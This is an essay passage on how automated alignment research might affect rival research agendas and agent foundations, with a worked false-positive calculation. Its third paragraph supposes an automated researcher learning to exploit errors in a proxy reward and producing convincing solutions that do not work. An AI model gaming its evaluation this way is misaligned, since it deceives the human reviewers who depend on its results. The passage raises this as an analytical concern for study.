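AI systems may change how much effort proliferation takes by doing some of the research themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study of automated alignment researchers that covered ten target failures. For seven of them, the study compared the systems' ideas with those of 28 human researchers. Such a comparison needs a failure people have already identified and a way to score attempts to fix it. The results therefore could not show whether AI can find a failure nobody has thought of, or choose the right concepts for a theory of agency.

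When a good score exists, cheap research helps rivals. A laboratory might try three hundred methods where it could once afford three, including some that no human would have risked a career on. The expensive part is then finding out which successes are real. Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 methods, ten of which work, and that a test passes 90 percent of the good methods and 5 percent of the bad ones. About 9 good methods and 50 bad ones would pass, so only about 15 percent of the apparent successes would be real.

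The problem gets worse if automated researchers learn to satisfy the test. Anthropic describes the general difficulty using a proxy reward R that people can measure and the true reward R\* that they care about. A model that can predict how human error makes R differ from R\* can raise R by exploiting those errors. An automated researcher could then produce convincing solutions that don't work, and human reviewers would have trouble noticing because their own mistakes had shaped the score.

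Automation could make it much cheaper to prove theorems in agent foundations, such as those about logical inductors, because a computer can reliably check a formal proof even if an untrusted system wrote it. Deciding whether a definition captures what matters about a goal-directed system would still take human judgement, since a proof checker would also accept valid theorems about the wrong definition. Unless funders also pay for that judgement, cheaper research will mostly produce more rivals within agendas that already have a way to score results, and agent foundations will remain about as expensive to pursue as before.
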